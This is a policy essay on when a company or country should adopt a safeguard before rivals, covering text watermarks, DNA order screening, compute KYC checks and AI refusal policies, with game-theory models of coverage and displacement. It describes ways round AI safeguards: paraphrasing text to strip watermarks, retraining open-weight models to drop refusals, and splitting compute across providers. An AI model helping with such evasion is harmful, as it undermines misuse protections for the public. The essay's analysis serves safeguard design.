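# Is It Worth Going First with a Safeguard That Needs Broad Adoption?

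## The question and the four safeguards

Companies that sell powerful technology often limit what their customers may do with it. Firms that make DNA to order check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, and AI companies train their chatbots to decline certain requests. Some precautions protect people even when only one supplier takes them. For example, a laboratory that locks its freezer secures its own samples whatever other laboratories do. Limits on customers are less effective when only one supplier adopts them, because someone it turns away can try another. A supplier that adopts such a limit before its competitors bears the burden immediately, while much of the protection comes only if the others follow. The question is when a company, an industry group or a country should go first anyway.

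OpenAI ran into the problem in October 2025. According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. One of the plan's six parts was to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, by then under way.

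It is less clear how the operators managed without ChatGPT. The user's messages mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can run or alter because their developers publish the parameters. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign likely used locally hosted Chinese models. But the operation also had hundreds of staff, who could have written a lot by hand. The campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI traced had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on one Japanese art site had 108. ChatGPT's refusal is probably not the main reason, since OpenAI concluded from its cases as a whole that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the AI-written content.

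A *first mover* is a company, group or country that voluntarily adopts a safeguard before its rivals do. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant supply (orders, models, computing power) to which the safeguard applies. *Displacement* occurs when refused or deterred customers move to a supplier without the safeguard, and the displacement rate is the share of those customers who move. If a supplier turns away a hundred would-be wrongdoers and ninety find another seller, the rate is 90%. The supplier has stopped ten people and may also have caused the other ninety some delay and expense.

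The *demonstration effect* is the change in the chance that rivals adopt a safeguard because someone has already used it. It can be positive, if rivals see that the safeguard works and customers stay, or negative, if they see customers leave. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on competing developers to cut precautions to avoid falling behind. When the displacement rate is low, the harm prevented can be enough to justify going first. When it is high, the case for going first depends mostly on the demonstration effect, which race dynamics may outweigh.

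Whether going first is worthwhile depends largely on who the customer is. Casual users give up at a modest hurdle or never notice that an alternative exists, while determined users have money, skill or time and look for a way around the safeguard. The four safeguards below target rather different mixes of these users.

### Text watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random number determines which one it prints. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the word after "The weather today was cold and" could be "overcast" or "grey", and readers hardly care which. A text watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can later recompute these numbers and check whether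 the word choices fit them better than chance would allow.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted. For each new token, the software hashes the previous four tokens together with the key. The result is a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. Each of a set of scoring functions then uses the seed to give every token a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss.

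The software then runs a knockout tournament. With three scoring functions, it draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities (a likely token may appear several times) and pairs them off. It keeps the token in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the four survivors under the second function and the last two under the third, then adds the winner to the text.

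To test a passage, the holder of the key recomputes all the coin tosses and averages them:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *m* the number of tournament rounds, and *g* the 0 or 1 that the function for round *ℓ* gives to token *x* under seed *r*. Text by a person should average about one half, because these random values played no part in choosing its words. Marked text averages higher. In a first-round match between two different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, since it has a 0 only if both tokens do. When both entrants are the same token, the average stays at one half, so the mark is faint where only one word will do. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica". The mark is also harder to detect in short passages, which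 have few tokens to average, and in much computer code, which leaves few free choices.

Watermarking a chatbot's text barely affects how readers rate it. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, well within chance.

A key can detect only text generated with it, so Anthropic's key gives no information about text from another company's model, even if that text is marked. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that a reader with a suspicious text must therefore try every developer's detector in turn, and that negative results may only mean that the right detector was not among them. The problem has shrunk for pictures, video and audio. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported on a public portal that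 reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. The portal does not cover text, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers can use the detector for Claude's text.

Google counts as a first mover because no law required it to mark Gemini's text in 2024. Anthropic does not, because it acted to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's mark for ChatGPT text in the EU, reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026), also came after the Act's marking rules took effect.

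A watermark doesn't stop anyone from using a model. It deters people who want to hide that a machine wrote their text, and makes it possible to identify AI text from people who don't try to hide it. Srinivasan's realistic aim is to make evasion harder for all but the most sophisticated users, so that most AI text carries a mark. During an election or a disaster, a malicious actor can choose an unmarked model. Someone who prefers a marked model can also use an unmarked one to rephrase its text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this can remove the watermark, though the text may get worse.

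Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, accept that watermarks are poor evidence about any single text and propose using them to measure AI use across large collections of text. They compare this to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. A preprint archive, for example, could estimate how much of its intake is machine-written without accusing any author. Marked text from casual users is enough for this, because most of them presumably leave the watermark in. But if only one company marks its text, the estimate is a lower bound, because it misses everything that other companies' models wrote.

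### Screening of DNA orders

Each week researchers order custom DNA from dozens of suppliers around the world. Synthesis screening means checking the sequence and the customer before filling an order. Staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology describe the usual process in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024). A researcher designs and submits a sequence. The supplier or a contractor checks the researcher and compares the sequence with a database of worrying ones, most of them from known pathogens and toxins. The supplier then either makes and ships the DNA or declines the order, and it may alert the authorities.

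The customer check can be mundane. Eurofins Genomics asks for an institution's name, addresses and a telephone number, according to its *Gene Synthesis Safety & Regulatory Compliance*. It wants its customers to belong to a genuine research or diagnostic institution. The company doesn't ship to P.O. boxes, requires a signature on delivery and keeps records of orders and even price quotes for at least four years. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) traces the two checks to an industry consortium in 2009 and the US health department in 2010. The department's later guidance, ASPR's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), also covers record-keeping. The consortium's own criteria add refusing and reporting orders, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

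A database match requires human judgement before a decision is made. Experts agree that certain pathogen sequences merit concern, but on little else. How worrying a piece of a virus is may depend on which piece it is and how long it is, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order it. So a match leads to follow-up with the customer, case by case.

The Commission's staff say screening works best against accidental orders and unsophisticated people who try to buy dangerous material directly. A capable state or group could make the DNA without a commercial supplier. Everyone in between could turn to a supplier that does not screen, a supplier abroad, or a benchtop synthesizer, which prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Countries that go first also risk displacement. The staff warn that even a national law could drive customers and suppliers to places without one if no other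 country follows.

### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Training a leading AI model takes so many specialised chips that most developers rent them from cloud companies. Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to fight financial crime. Before serving a customer, they verify who the customer is and, where needed, what the customer wants the service for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how sellers of computing power could do the same. They wanted the US government to require these checks, but a cloud company could run most of the scheme on its own.

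The seller first counts the operations a customer has run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed in actual use, and the running time in seconds. A thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of peak for 30 days, perform about 10^24 operations. The seller can work this out from billing and usage records, without looking at the customer's code or data.

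The fuller check starts when a customer approaches a set threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount of computing used to train the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The customer provides proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and says in general terms what the computing is for. The seller checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists. It then keeps watching for use that does not fit the stated purpose, reports high-risk cases and can cut off access at any moment, which is impossible with a chip already sold. Cloud companies do part of this today. Four vendors in the *Beyond Training* (2026) survey, including Amazon, Anthropic and Google, verify accounts and keep logs that can be traced to a customer, which is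 less than full KYC.

No customer crosses a threshold of that size by accident. The customer to be stopped is an organisation with a large budget and a reason to conceal itself, such as a company that fronts for a foreign military. It is also likely to know how to evade such checks. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. Similarly, a customer whom one provider refuses can spread the work over several providers or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

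This handicaps a lone adopter of KYC more than it does a lone DNA screener. The adopter may misjudge even the customers it keeps, because it sees only the work they run on its own computers, and the amount they run with each company may be below the threshold. Cloud companies would have to share information to work out a customer's total, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. However, only a handful of companies rent out computing on this scale, so a few adoptions could raise coverage substantially.

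### Refusal policies

A refusal policy is a supplier's rule that its AI will not do certain tasks, or that the supplier will not sell it for certain uses. The supplier applies the first kind of rule by training the model to decline those tasks, and may add software that scans requests and answers for what the training missed. It applies the second kind by forbidding certain uses or customers in its terms of sale, then finding and closing accounts that break those terms.

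In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign, but the same user was also getting it to edit reports on other covert operations, which stopped only when OpenAI banned the account. A model's refusals depend mostly on the request and its immediate context, and an innocuous-looking editing request reveals little about the operation behind it, but investigators can look at the whole account.

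Some tasks are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. The training organisation BlueDot gives the example of finding security holes in a bank's software, where an AI should help a genuine security firm but not an unknown entity in North Korea. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme applies this principle to get such capabilities to legitimate defenders. Refusing requests based on who is asking requires its own identity checks. BlueDot lists the drawbacks of these checks, including the cost, the barrier to some honest users and the risk of tying a verified name to intimate conversations.

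Refusals are meant to stop everyone from casually malicious individuals to state agencies, and a policy that works on the first group may barely slow the second. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that use several AI models for one purpose. When one model refuses, these groups can use another tool. An open-weight model is the most convenient substitute, because users can retrain it to drop its refusals and no company can close their account.

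### What an adopter gains alone

Part of the benefit of these safeguards does not depend on the rest of the market. Without that part, hardly anyone would go first. The best-documented private gain is that a company learns how its own product is misused. Because OpenAI monitored the account of the user it had refused, it learned of an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 named tactics, and it could match some of those tactics to posts on other platforms. This knowledge came from the monitoring rather than the refusal, and the user's carelessness in returning helped. A more disciplined operator would have taken the editing elsewhere too, and OpenAI would have learned nothing more.

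The other safeguards also give useful information to the companies that adopt them. A cloud company with KYC knows who is training large models on its machines. A DNA supplier that keeps its records can help an investigator. A company that watermarks its model's text can check where that text turns up, or keep it out of the training data for its next model, since training on AI output can make models worse.

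Lower liability and a better reputation are also plausible gains, most clearly for the DNA supplier and the cloud company, which would not want a court or a newspaper to trace a pathogen or a weapons programme back to an order they had not checked. But these gains are not always enough to make companies act. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks met them. For most banks, having a legal duty and a reputation to protect did not outweigh the effort of reporting. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

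The remaining benefits depend on broad adoption. If most providers watermarked their text, people could learn something from the absence of a mark in an unknown text. But *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that if users can move to an unmarked competitor, a provider may accept lower quality and higher costs without getting the full social benefit, and whoever pays to embed the mark may not be the one who gains from checking it. In DNA synthesis, the shared benefit is that a would-be poisoner can't find a seller. A supplier that screens alone avoids filling dangerous orders itself, but it takes on an expense that its competitors avoid. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues for a legal requirement partly to remove that disadvantage, though it adds that free screening tools have made the expense much smaller.

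Know-your-customer (KYC) checks show each customer's total computing only when sellers combine their records. Broad adoption of refusal policies would deny the refused capability to people who cannot build their own model, but a single good open-weight model without refusals is enough to give them access.

| Safeguard | Who acts | What it blocks | Where a refused or deterred customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
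| Text watermark | The company that runs the AI model | Passing off the model's text as human work; it blocks no request | An unmarked model, either to write the text or to rephrase it |
| Synthesis screening | The DNA supplier | Orders for dangerous sequences, or from customers without a credible identity or purpose | A supplier that does not screen, perhaps abroad; a benchtop synthesizer |
| KYC check | The seller of computing power | Large amounts of computing for hidden or barred customers | A seller that does not check; several sellers at once; the customer's own chips |
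| Refusal policy | The AI company | Help with forbidden tasks; sales for forbidden uses | A more permissive company; an open-weight model on the customer's own machines |

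## How the benefit grows with the share of suppliers that adopt

When half the suppliers adopt a safeguard, the public may get half the possible protection, most of it, or almost none. This depends on how the suppliers' efforts combine and on how many suppliers a refused customer will try.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

A *public good* benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of what individuals contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other rules. The amount everyone gets is set by the smallest contribution for a *weakest-link good* and by the largest for a *best-shot good*.

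Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the rules with the walls of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the least diligent builder decides whether the city falls. And if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. For two builders who put in efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the strength of the defence is

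$$F_{\text{sum}}=x_1+x_2,\qquad F_{\text{weakest link}}=\min(x_1,x_2),\qquad F_{\text{best shot}}=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

Each builder weighs the cost of effort against the expected benefit, which is the chance that the defence holds times what that is worth to the builder. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the builder with more to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the other free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, building higher than the other builder is wasted effort, so the two match each other, up to the height that the less interested one wants. Any shared height from zero up to that limit is stable. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments confirmed it.

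That argument is encouraging for weakest-link safeguards only if everyone who builds part of the wall also lives behind it. But a DNA supplier that ships a dangerous order earns money from it and bears only a small part of any harm. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says that suppliers see almost no private benefit in screening, partly because misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker. Such a supplier has little reason to match a careful competitor.

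The number of suppliers matters too. Varian shows that when the cost of taking care differs between participants, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the least careful participant, since any newcomer may be the one with the highest cost. IFP counts roughly 200 sellers of gene-length DNA worldwide, far more than the handful of large cloud companies.

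Few real cases fit either of Hirshleifer's two rules exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the rules as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. In a weaker-link case, the least careful participants affect the result more than the others do, but they don't determine it alone.

### DNA screening and the persistent buyer

Where DNA screening falls on this scale depends on the buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that ten suppliers have equal market shares, and each one that screens catches 90% of bad orders, independently of the others. The 90% figure is an assumption.

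The first type of buyer picks one supplier at random and gives up if refused. If only one of the ten suppliers screens, these buyers have a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and it refuses 90% of those who do, so screening stops 9% of them overall. Each additional supplier that screens adds nine percentage points, so eight stop 72%.

A more persistent buyer tries up to three different suppliers and needs only one of them to ship. To stop this buyer, all three have to be screeners and all three have to catch the order. With *s* screeners, the chance is

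$$P(\text{stopped})=\frac{\binom{s}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}}\times 0.9^3$$

The fraction is the share of all possible trios of suppliers made up entirely of screeners. With eight screeners it is 56 out of 120, which gives a 34% chance of stopping the buyer. Screening against this buyer is a weaker-link good, because the first two adopters add nothing to that chance, while the tenth adds 22 percentage points.

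A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen will order from one of them. Screening is then a pure weakest-link good, which has no benefit until every supplier adopts it, so screening by nine out of ten suppliers is no more useful than screening by one.

| Suppliers that screen | Stopped: buyer tries one at random | Stopped: buyer tries three at random | Three tries, screeners warn each other | Three tries, all ten suppliers act on warnings | Three tries, buyer knows who does not screen |
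|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 6% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| 8 | 72% | 34% | 42% | 72% | 0% |
| 9 | 81% | 51% | 63% | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The two columns on warnings show what happens if suppliers report refused orders. When a screener catches an order and warns the other screeners, they turn the same buyer away without having to spot the sequence again. This raises the figure for eight screeners from 34% to 42%. The gain is modest because the buyer can still reach one of the two suppliers that ignore warnings.

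The benefit is much larger if suppliers that don't screen sequences also check buyers' names against the shared list. Trying three suppliers then gives a buyer no better chance than trying one, and a lone screener stops 9% of persistent buyers instead of none. Having other suppliers use the list helps that screener more than better detection would, because without the list, even perfect detection at one supplier would stop none of the buyers who try three. However, the list works only if suppliers verify their customers' identities, because otherwise a refused buyer can order again under another name.

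A supplier can report a buyer to the police without its competitors' cooperation. Suppose each refusal gives the police a 50% chance of catching the buyer before the next attempt. Eight screeners then stop 57% of persistent buyers, up from 34% without reporting, and a lone screener stops 4.5%. Reporting moves screening towards the best-shot end of the scale, since one alert supplier can be enough if the buyer approaches it.

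The number of reports would be manageable. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) tested a screening program on over 67 million base pairs of real orders from the United States, Europe and China, and estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first-pass denial. Many of those orders would presumably come from laboratories permitted to handle the pathogen. A shared list of every first-pass denial could therefore cut an honest laboratory off from all suppliers at once, so someone would have to review each case before adding it.

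None of this affects the informed buyer, who never approaches a supplier that screens. That is why IFP wants to keep buyers uncertain about who screens. IFP worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande on a model of how a buyer might behave. The buyer may give up before ordering, may identify a supplier that doesn't screen or pick a supplier at random, and may try again after a refusal unless the police step in. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made hardly any difference, but the gains came quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. IFP chose 80% as its goal for 2030, while acknowledging that nothing special happens at exactly that figure. The three-try column in the table follows a similar pattern. IFP publishes the steps of the model without the probabilities, so it is hard to tell how strongly the evidence supports a bend at 50–60% rather than at, say, 70%.

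IFP also argues that the weakest-link view underrates deterrence, and gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. But a professional thief steals many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals fifty has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who wants a single dangerous sequence may need only one successful order, so low coverage should deter them much less.

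Uncertainty about who screens also makes others less likely to copy a first mover, since rivals can't follow an example they don't know about. If the only screener out of ten suppliers announces itself, buyers learn to avoid it, and the share of one-try buyers stopped falls from 9% to zero. If nine announce themselves, buyers can work out who the tenth is, and the share falls from 81% to zero. The loss from publicity is therefore small early on, when publicity is most useful for persuading others, but large later, when an industry group might want to publish a list of members that screen.

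### What a mark reveals, and what its absence reveals

Watermarks have a similar split, this time between two inferences a reader can draw. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI wrote half of all texts, that a detector finds the mark in 80% of marked texts, and that it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If a share *c* of AI text carries a mark, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{mark found})=\frac{0.8c}{0.8c+0.01}$$

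$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no mark found})=\frac{1-0.8c}{(1-0.8c)+0.99}$$

At 20% coverage, a detected mark means a 94% chance that AI wrote the text. At 95% coverage it means 99%, so most of this benefit comes from the first large adopter. But when the detector finds no mark at 20% coverage, the chance of AI authorship falls only from 50%, the reader's estimate without a detector, to 46%, which is barely worth the trouble of checking. At 95% coverage the chance falls to 20%. Even full coverage would leave 17%, because the detector misses a fifth of marked texts.

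The first formula ignores the chance that the detector wrongly flags unmarked AI text or text with another company's mark, but this hardly matters here. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) tested two watermarking schemes on 300 texts per condition, and their detectors flagged 2.3% and 1.7% of texts generated with a different scheme. Assuming a 2% false-flag rate for all AI text outside the adopter's coverage changes the 94% by less than one percentage point.

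The assumption that AI wrote half the texts matters far more. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* gives an example where only one text in a thousand carries a mark. A detector that finds 90% of marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other texts would produce about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones per million texts, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right. A small company that watermarks alone may be in this position, because its text is rare among everything a school or website checks.

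More adoption can also increase false alarms. If ten companies each use a separate detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and the errors are independent, about 10% of human texts will trigger at least one detector. At 95% coverage, a hit on any of the ten then means an 89% chance that the text is AI-generated, instead of 99%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves a related result for a watermark with many possible keys, where the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% error rate is good enough for schools or spam filters. The companies could bring the combined rate back to about 1% by tightening each detector's threshold to a 0.1% error rate, but the detectors would then miss more marked text. Srinivasan's proposed public registry would make all the detectors easier to find and query, but it wouldn't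 reduce false alarms unless someone also adjusted the thresholds for the number of tests.

The wastewater-style measurement that Susser and colleagues propose is the clearest case of a sum, because each adopter adds its own texts to the count. In an archive of 1,000 texts, half of them by AI, 20% coverage would mean 100 watermarked texts. Suppose the detector finds 80 of those and wrongly flags about nine others. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total of 89 to the true 100. At 95% coverage, the corrected number would be 475, close to the real total of 500 AI texts. Users also have little to gain from removing the marks. Susser and colleagues expect more people to remove watermarks when a platform uses them to ban content than when it only measures how much there is.

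A company can also use its watermark to catch competitors who train a model on its output without permission, a practice known as distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark designed partly for this purpose. Traces of the watermark that are too faint to detect in one of the competing model's texts can be detected across many. The company needs only its own watermark and a large sample of the suspect model's output, so this benefit doesn't depend on how many other companies adopt watermarks.

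### Computing power and refusals

The benefit of identity checks on buyers of computing power is closer to a sum of what each supplier contributes than the benefit of DNA screening is, because a large training run needs a lot of hardware. The genome of the virus behind COVID-19 is only 30,000 bases long, so a single DNA supplier may be able to provide all the pieces. If the only seller of computing power that doesn't check has 2,000 chips to spare, a customer who wants 10,000 chips for a month would need at least five months to do the same work.

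As long as sellers without checks have at least 10,000 free chips among them and the customer can split the work, another company's adoption does little more than inconvenience the customer. Once they have fewer than that, each further adoption adds delay. The benefit therefore depends on how much spare capacity remains unchecked rather than on how many companies have adopted checks, so a check by one very large cloud company may matter more than checks by ten small ones.

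Refusal policies are closest to the weakest-link case, because any number of people can copy an open-weight model. A wrongdoer can get roughly the capability of the best model without effective refusals, however many other models refuse. But only models capable of the dangerous task count toward coverage, so a company with the only such model has complete coverage by itself. Its refusals protect the public until a rival catches up, and may then lose most of their value within a single release. A company that trails the leaders never has this period of complete coverage.

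Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies weakest-link reasoning to AI safety as a whole. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company therefore separates recommendations that it won't commit to following alone from what it plans to do regardless of competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had promised in an earlier version to pause if adequate protections weren't ready.

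The distinction is sensible, but the weakest-link argument is stronger for a pause than for refusals. A company that pauses can lose its place among the leaders, and with it much of its influence over later models. Refusing a narrow set of weapons requests loses few customers, so it can be worthwhile even when the public benefit is modest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that it shouldn't stop alone.

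### When others' choices make adoption worthwhile

The public's gain from a safeguard doesn't determine whether a company will adopt it. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice. Most ice hockey players at the time didn't wear helmets. One told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

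Schelling draws two curves, one for the payoff from each choice, against the number of other people who choose restraint. A version with straight lines shows how this works for a safeguard. Let *m* be the number of other suppliers that have adopted it. Every supplier, adopter or not, gains *b* from each of those adoptions, for example because a scandal in the industry becomes less likely. Adopting costs *c*, brings a private gain *a*, and brings a further gain *s* for each other adopter, perhaps because customers start to expect the safeguard. The payoffs are

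$$\text{stay out: } bm\qquad\qquad \text{adopt: } bm+a-c+sm$$

A supplier does better by adopting when *a* + *sm* is greater than *c*. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there are ten suppliers, with *a* = 4, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *s* = 1. A lone adopter loses 6. Three suppliers that adopt together break even, and four or more come out ahead of where they started, although in a group of four to six each would do better still by dropping out. Once seven have adopted, the remaining three gain by joining. The point at which enough suppliers have adopted a measure that the rest gain by following is called *tipping*.

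Schelling calls the smallest group that benefits from acting together *k*, which here is four. It takes a larger group to make everyone else want to join. An industry consortium of four could benefit its members and still never grow, and it would need an enforceable agreement to keep them from leaving. This is one reason to ask whether a consortium should go first even when no single company should.

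Without the extra gain *s*, a supplier with *a* below *c* never wants to adopt, however many others have. Schelling calls this a multiperson prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by staying out, although all would be better off if all joined. The incentive to stay out can even grow with the number of adopters. Whalers who ignore a quota catch more when others respect it, and if enough outsiders hunt without limit, no group of whalers can benefit from restraint. DNA suppliers that screen refuse few orders, so a supplier that doesn't screen gains little business from those refusals. It gains more if honest customers dislike the paperwork and delay at competitors that screen.

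Customers can also push suppliers towards screening. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that began using a premium screening tool because its customers had to buy DNA from a company that screens in order to qualify for US research grants. In the formula, the grant rule raised *a*, and the supplier no longer had to wait for its competitors to adopt.

When the curves cross, everyone can be stuck at the worse outcome because nobody moves without confidence that others will follow. A promise may not provide that confidence. After a stick fractured a teammate's skull, the Boston player Don Awrey told *Newsweek* that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said. Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see that he wasn't wearing one. Schelling assumes that people can see what others choose, as they can with helmets, and warns that this is an especially easy case. A rival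 can't easily tell how carefully a DNA supplier screens or how closely a cloud company checks its customers, so a first mover may have to prove that it bears the cost.

### What one adopter can count on

A supplier that acts alone can expect to stop careless buyers in proportion to its market share. One of ten equal DNA suppliers stops 9% of those who try only once, but one of 200 stops less than half a percent. A company that watermarks alone can recognise its own text and detect copying of its model. An AI company with a unique capability can withhold it for as long as its lead lasts. Whether persistent buyers are stopped, and what a missing watermark means, depend on what other companies do.

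A first mover can also contribute a method that others can copy, which is useful at any level of coverage. Examples include Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted, and the free tools for screening DNA sequences. These are best-shot goods, where one good version is enough for everyone. The theory predicts the most free-riding for such goods, so the company with the most to gain may have to do the work without waiting for partners.

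The examples give each buyer a fixed number of attempts, which is a simplification. Each refusal takes time and may frighten some people off, while others have a benchtop synthesizer or their own chips and need no supplier. The examples also assume that suppliers make errors independently. If all ten DNA suppliers used the same database, they would miss the same orders. Repeating a refused order would then be pointless, so the suppliers would stop 90% of buyers who try three times, instead of 73%. But anyone who found a gap in the database could use it at every supplier.

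The calculations also leave out the honest customers whom a safeguard delays or wrongly refuses, whose number grows with coverage. They treat each supplier's decision as fixed, although competitors can respond to a first mover by copying it or by seeking the customers it turns away.

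## Models of how rivals respond to a first mover

Besides copying a first mover or courting its refused customers, rivals may do less themselves because someone else is now dealing with the problem. A simple formula shows how much depends on which of these they do. Let *V* be the value to the public of going first:

$$V=s(1-d)h+qH-c$$

The direct benefit, *s*(1 − *d*)*h*, is the harm the first mover prevents by itself, where *s* is its share of all misuse attempts, *d* is the displacement rate, and *h* is the harm if every attempt succeeded. The demonstration effect *q* is the added chance that the safeguard becomes standard because someone went first, and *H* is the further harm avoided if it does. The first mover's loss *c* includes any influence over the industry that it gives up by falling behind.

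Suppose a company receives 30% of the misuse attempts, 90% of refused customers move elsewhere, and *h* is 100, *H* is 80 and *c* is 5. The company prevents 3 units of harm by itself, which is less than the cost. If going first raises the chance of broad adoption by five percentage points, it adds another 4 units, and *V* is +2. If it raises the chance by only one point, *V* is −1.2. The break-even increase is 2.5 points, and few people could estimate the increase precisely enough to tell one point from five.

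The displacement rate, meaning the share of refused customers who find another supplier, matters just as much. If nobody will ever follow, going first is still worthwhile in this example as long as that rate is below 83%. But the formula holds only if displaced customers do the same amount of harm as before. If a laxer supplier gives them more help and they do 20% more harm as a result, the direct benefit falls from +3 to −2.4.

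The demonstration effect can also be negative, and it measures only the difference that going first makes. If a law was about to require the safeguard anyway, *q* is close to zero even if every rival adopts the following year.

### Rivals that do less

*Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens when one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out the model, in which every country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own. Each extra unit of reduction is worth less than the one before and costs more.

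For example, suppose that the next unit of reduction is worth 12 minus the total already cut to each of two countries, and that it costs a country as much as the number of units that country has already cut. Acting independently, each country cuts 4 units. If one cuts 6 to set an example, the other does best by cutting only 3. The total rises from 8 to 9, so the second country's response offsets half of the first country's extra effort. The first country ends up 6.5 worse off, and the second 7 better off.

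In this simple game the total always improves a little, because the neighbour withdraws less than the first country adds. According to Brandt, Hoel also found that a unilateral cut could raise total emissions in the worst case. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its own government for such a cut.

Rivals can withdraw effort only if they were making some. A DNA supplier that never screened can't screen less when a competitor starts. The loss is more likely among those already working on the problem, such as a government that postpones a law because the leading companies seem to be handling it. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish this kind of free riding from carbon leakage, where polluting production moves abroad. Leakage corresponds to displacement, so it belongs in *d*, while free riding lowers *q*. A first mover can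 face either one without the other.

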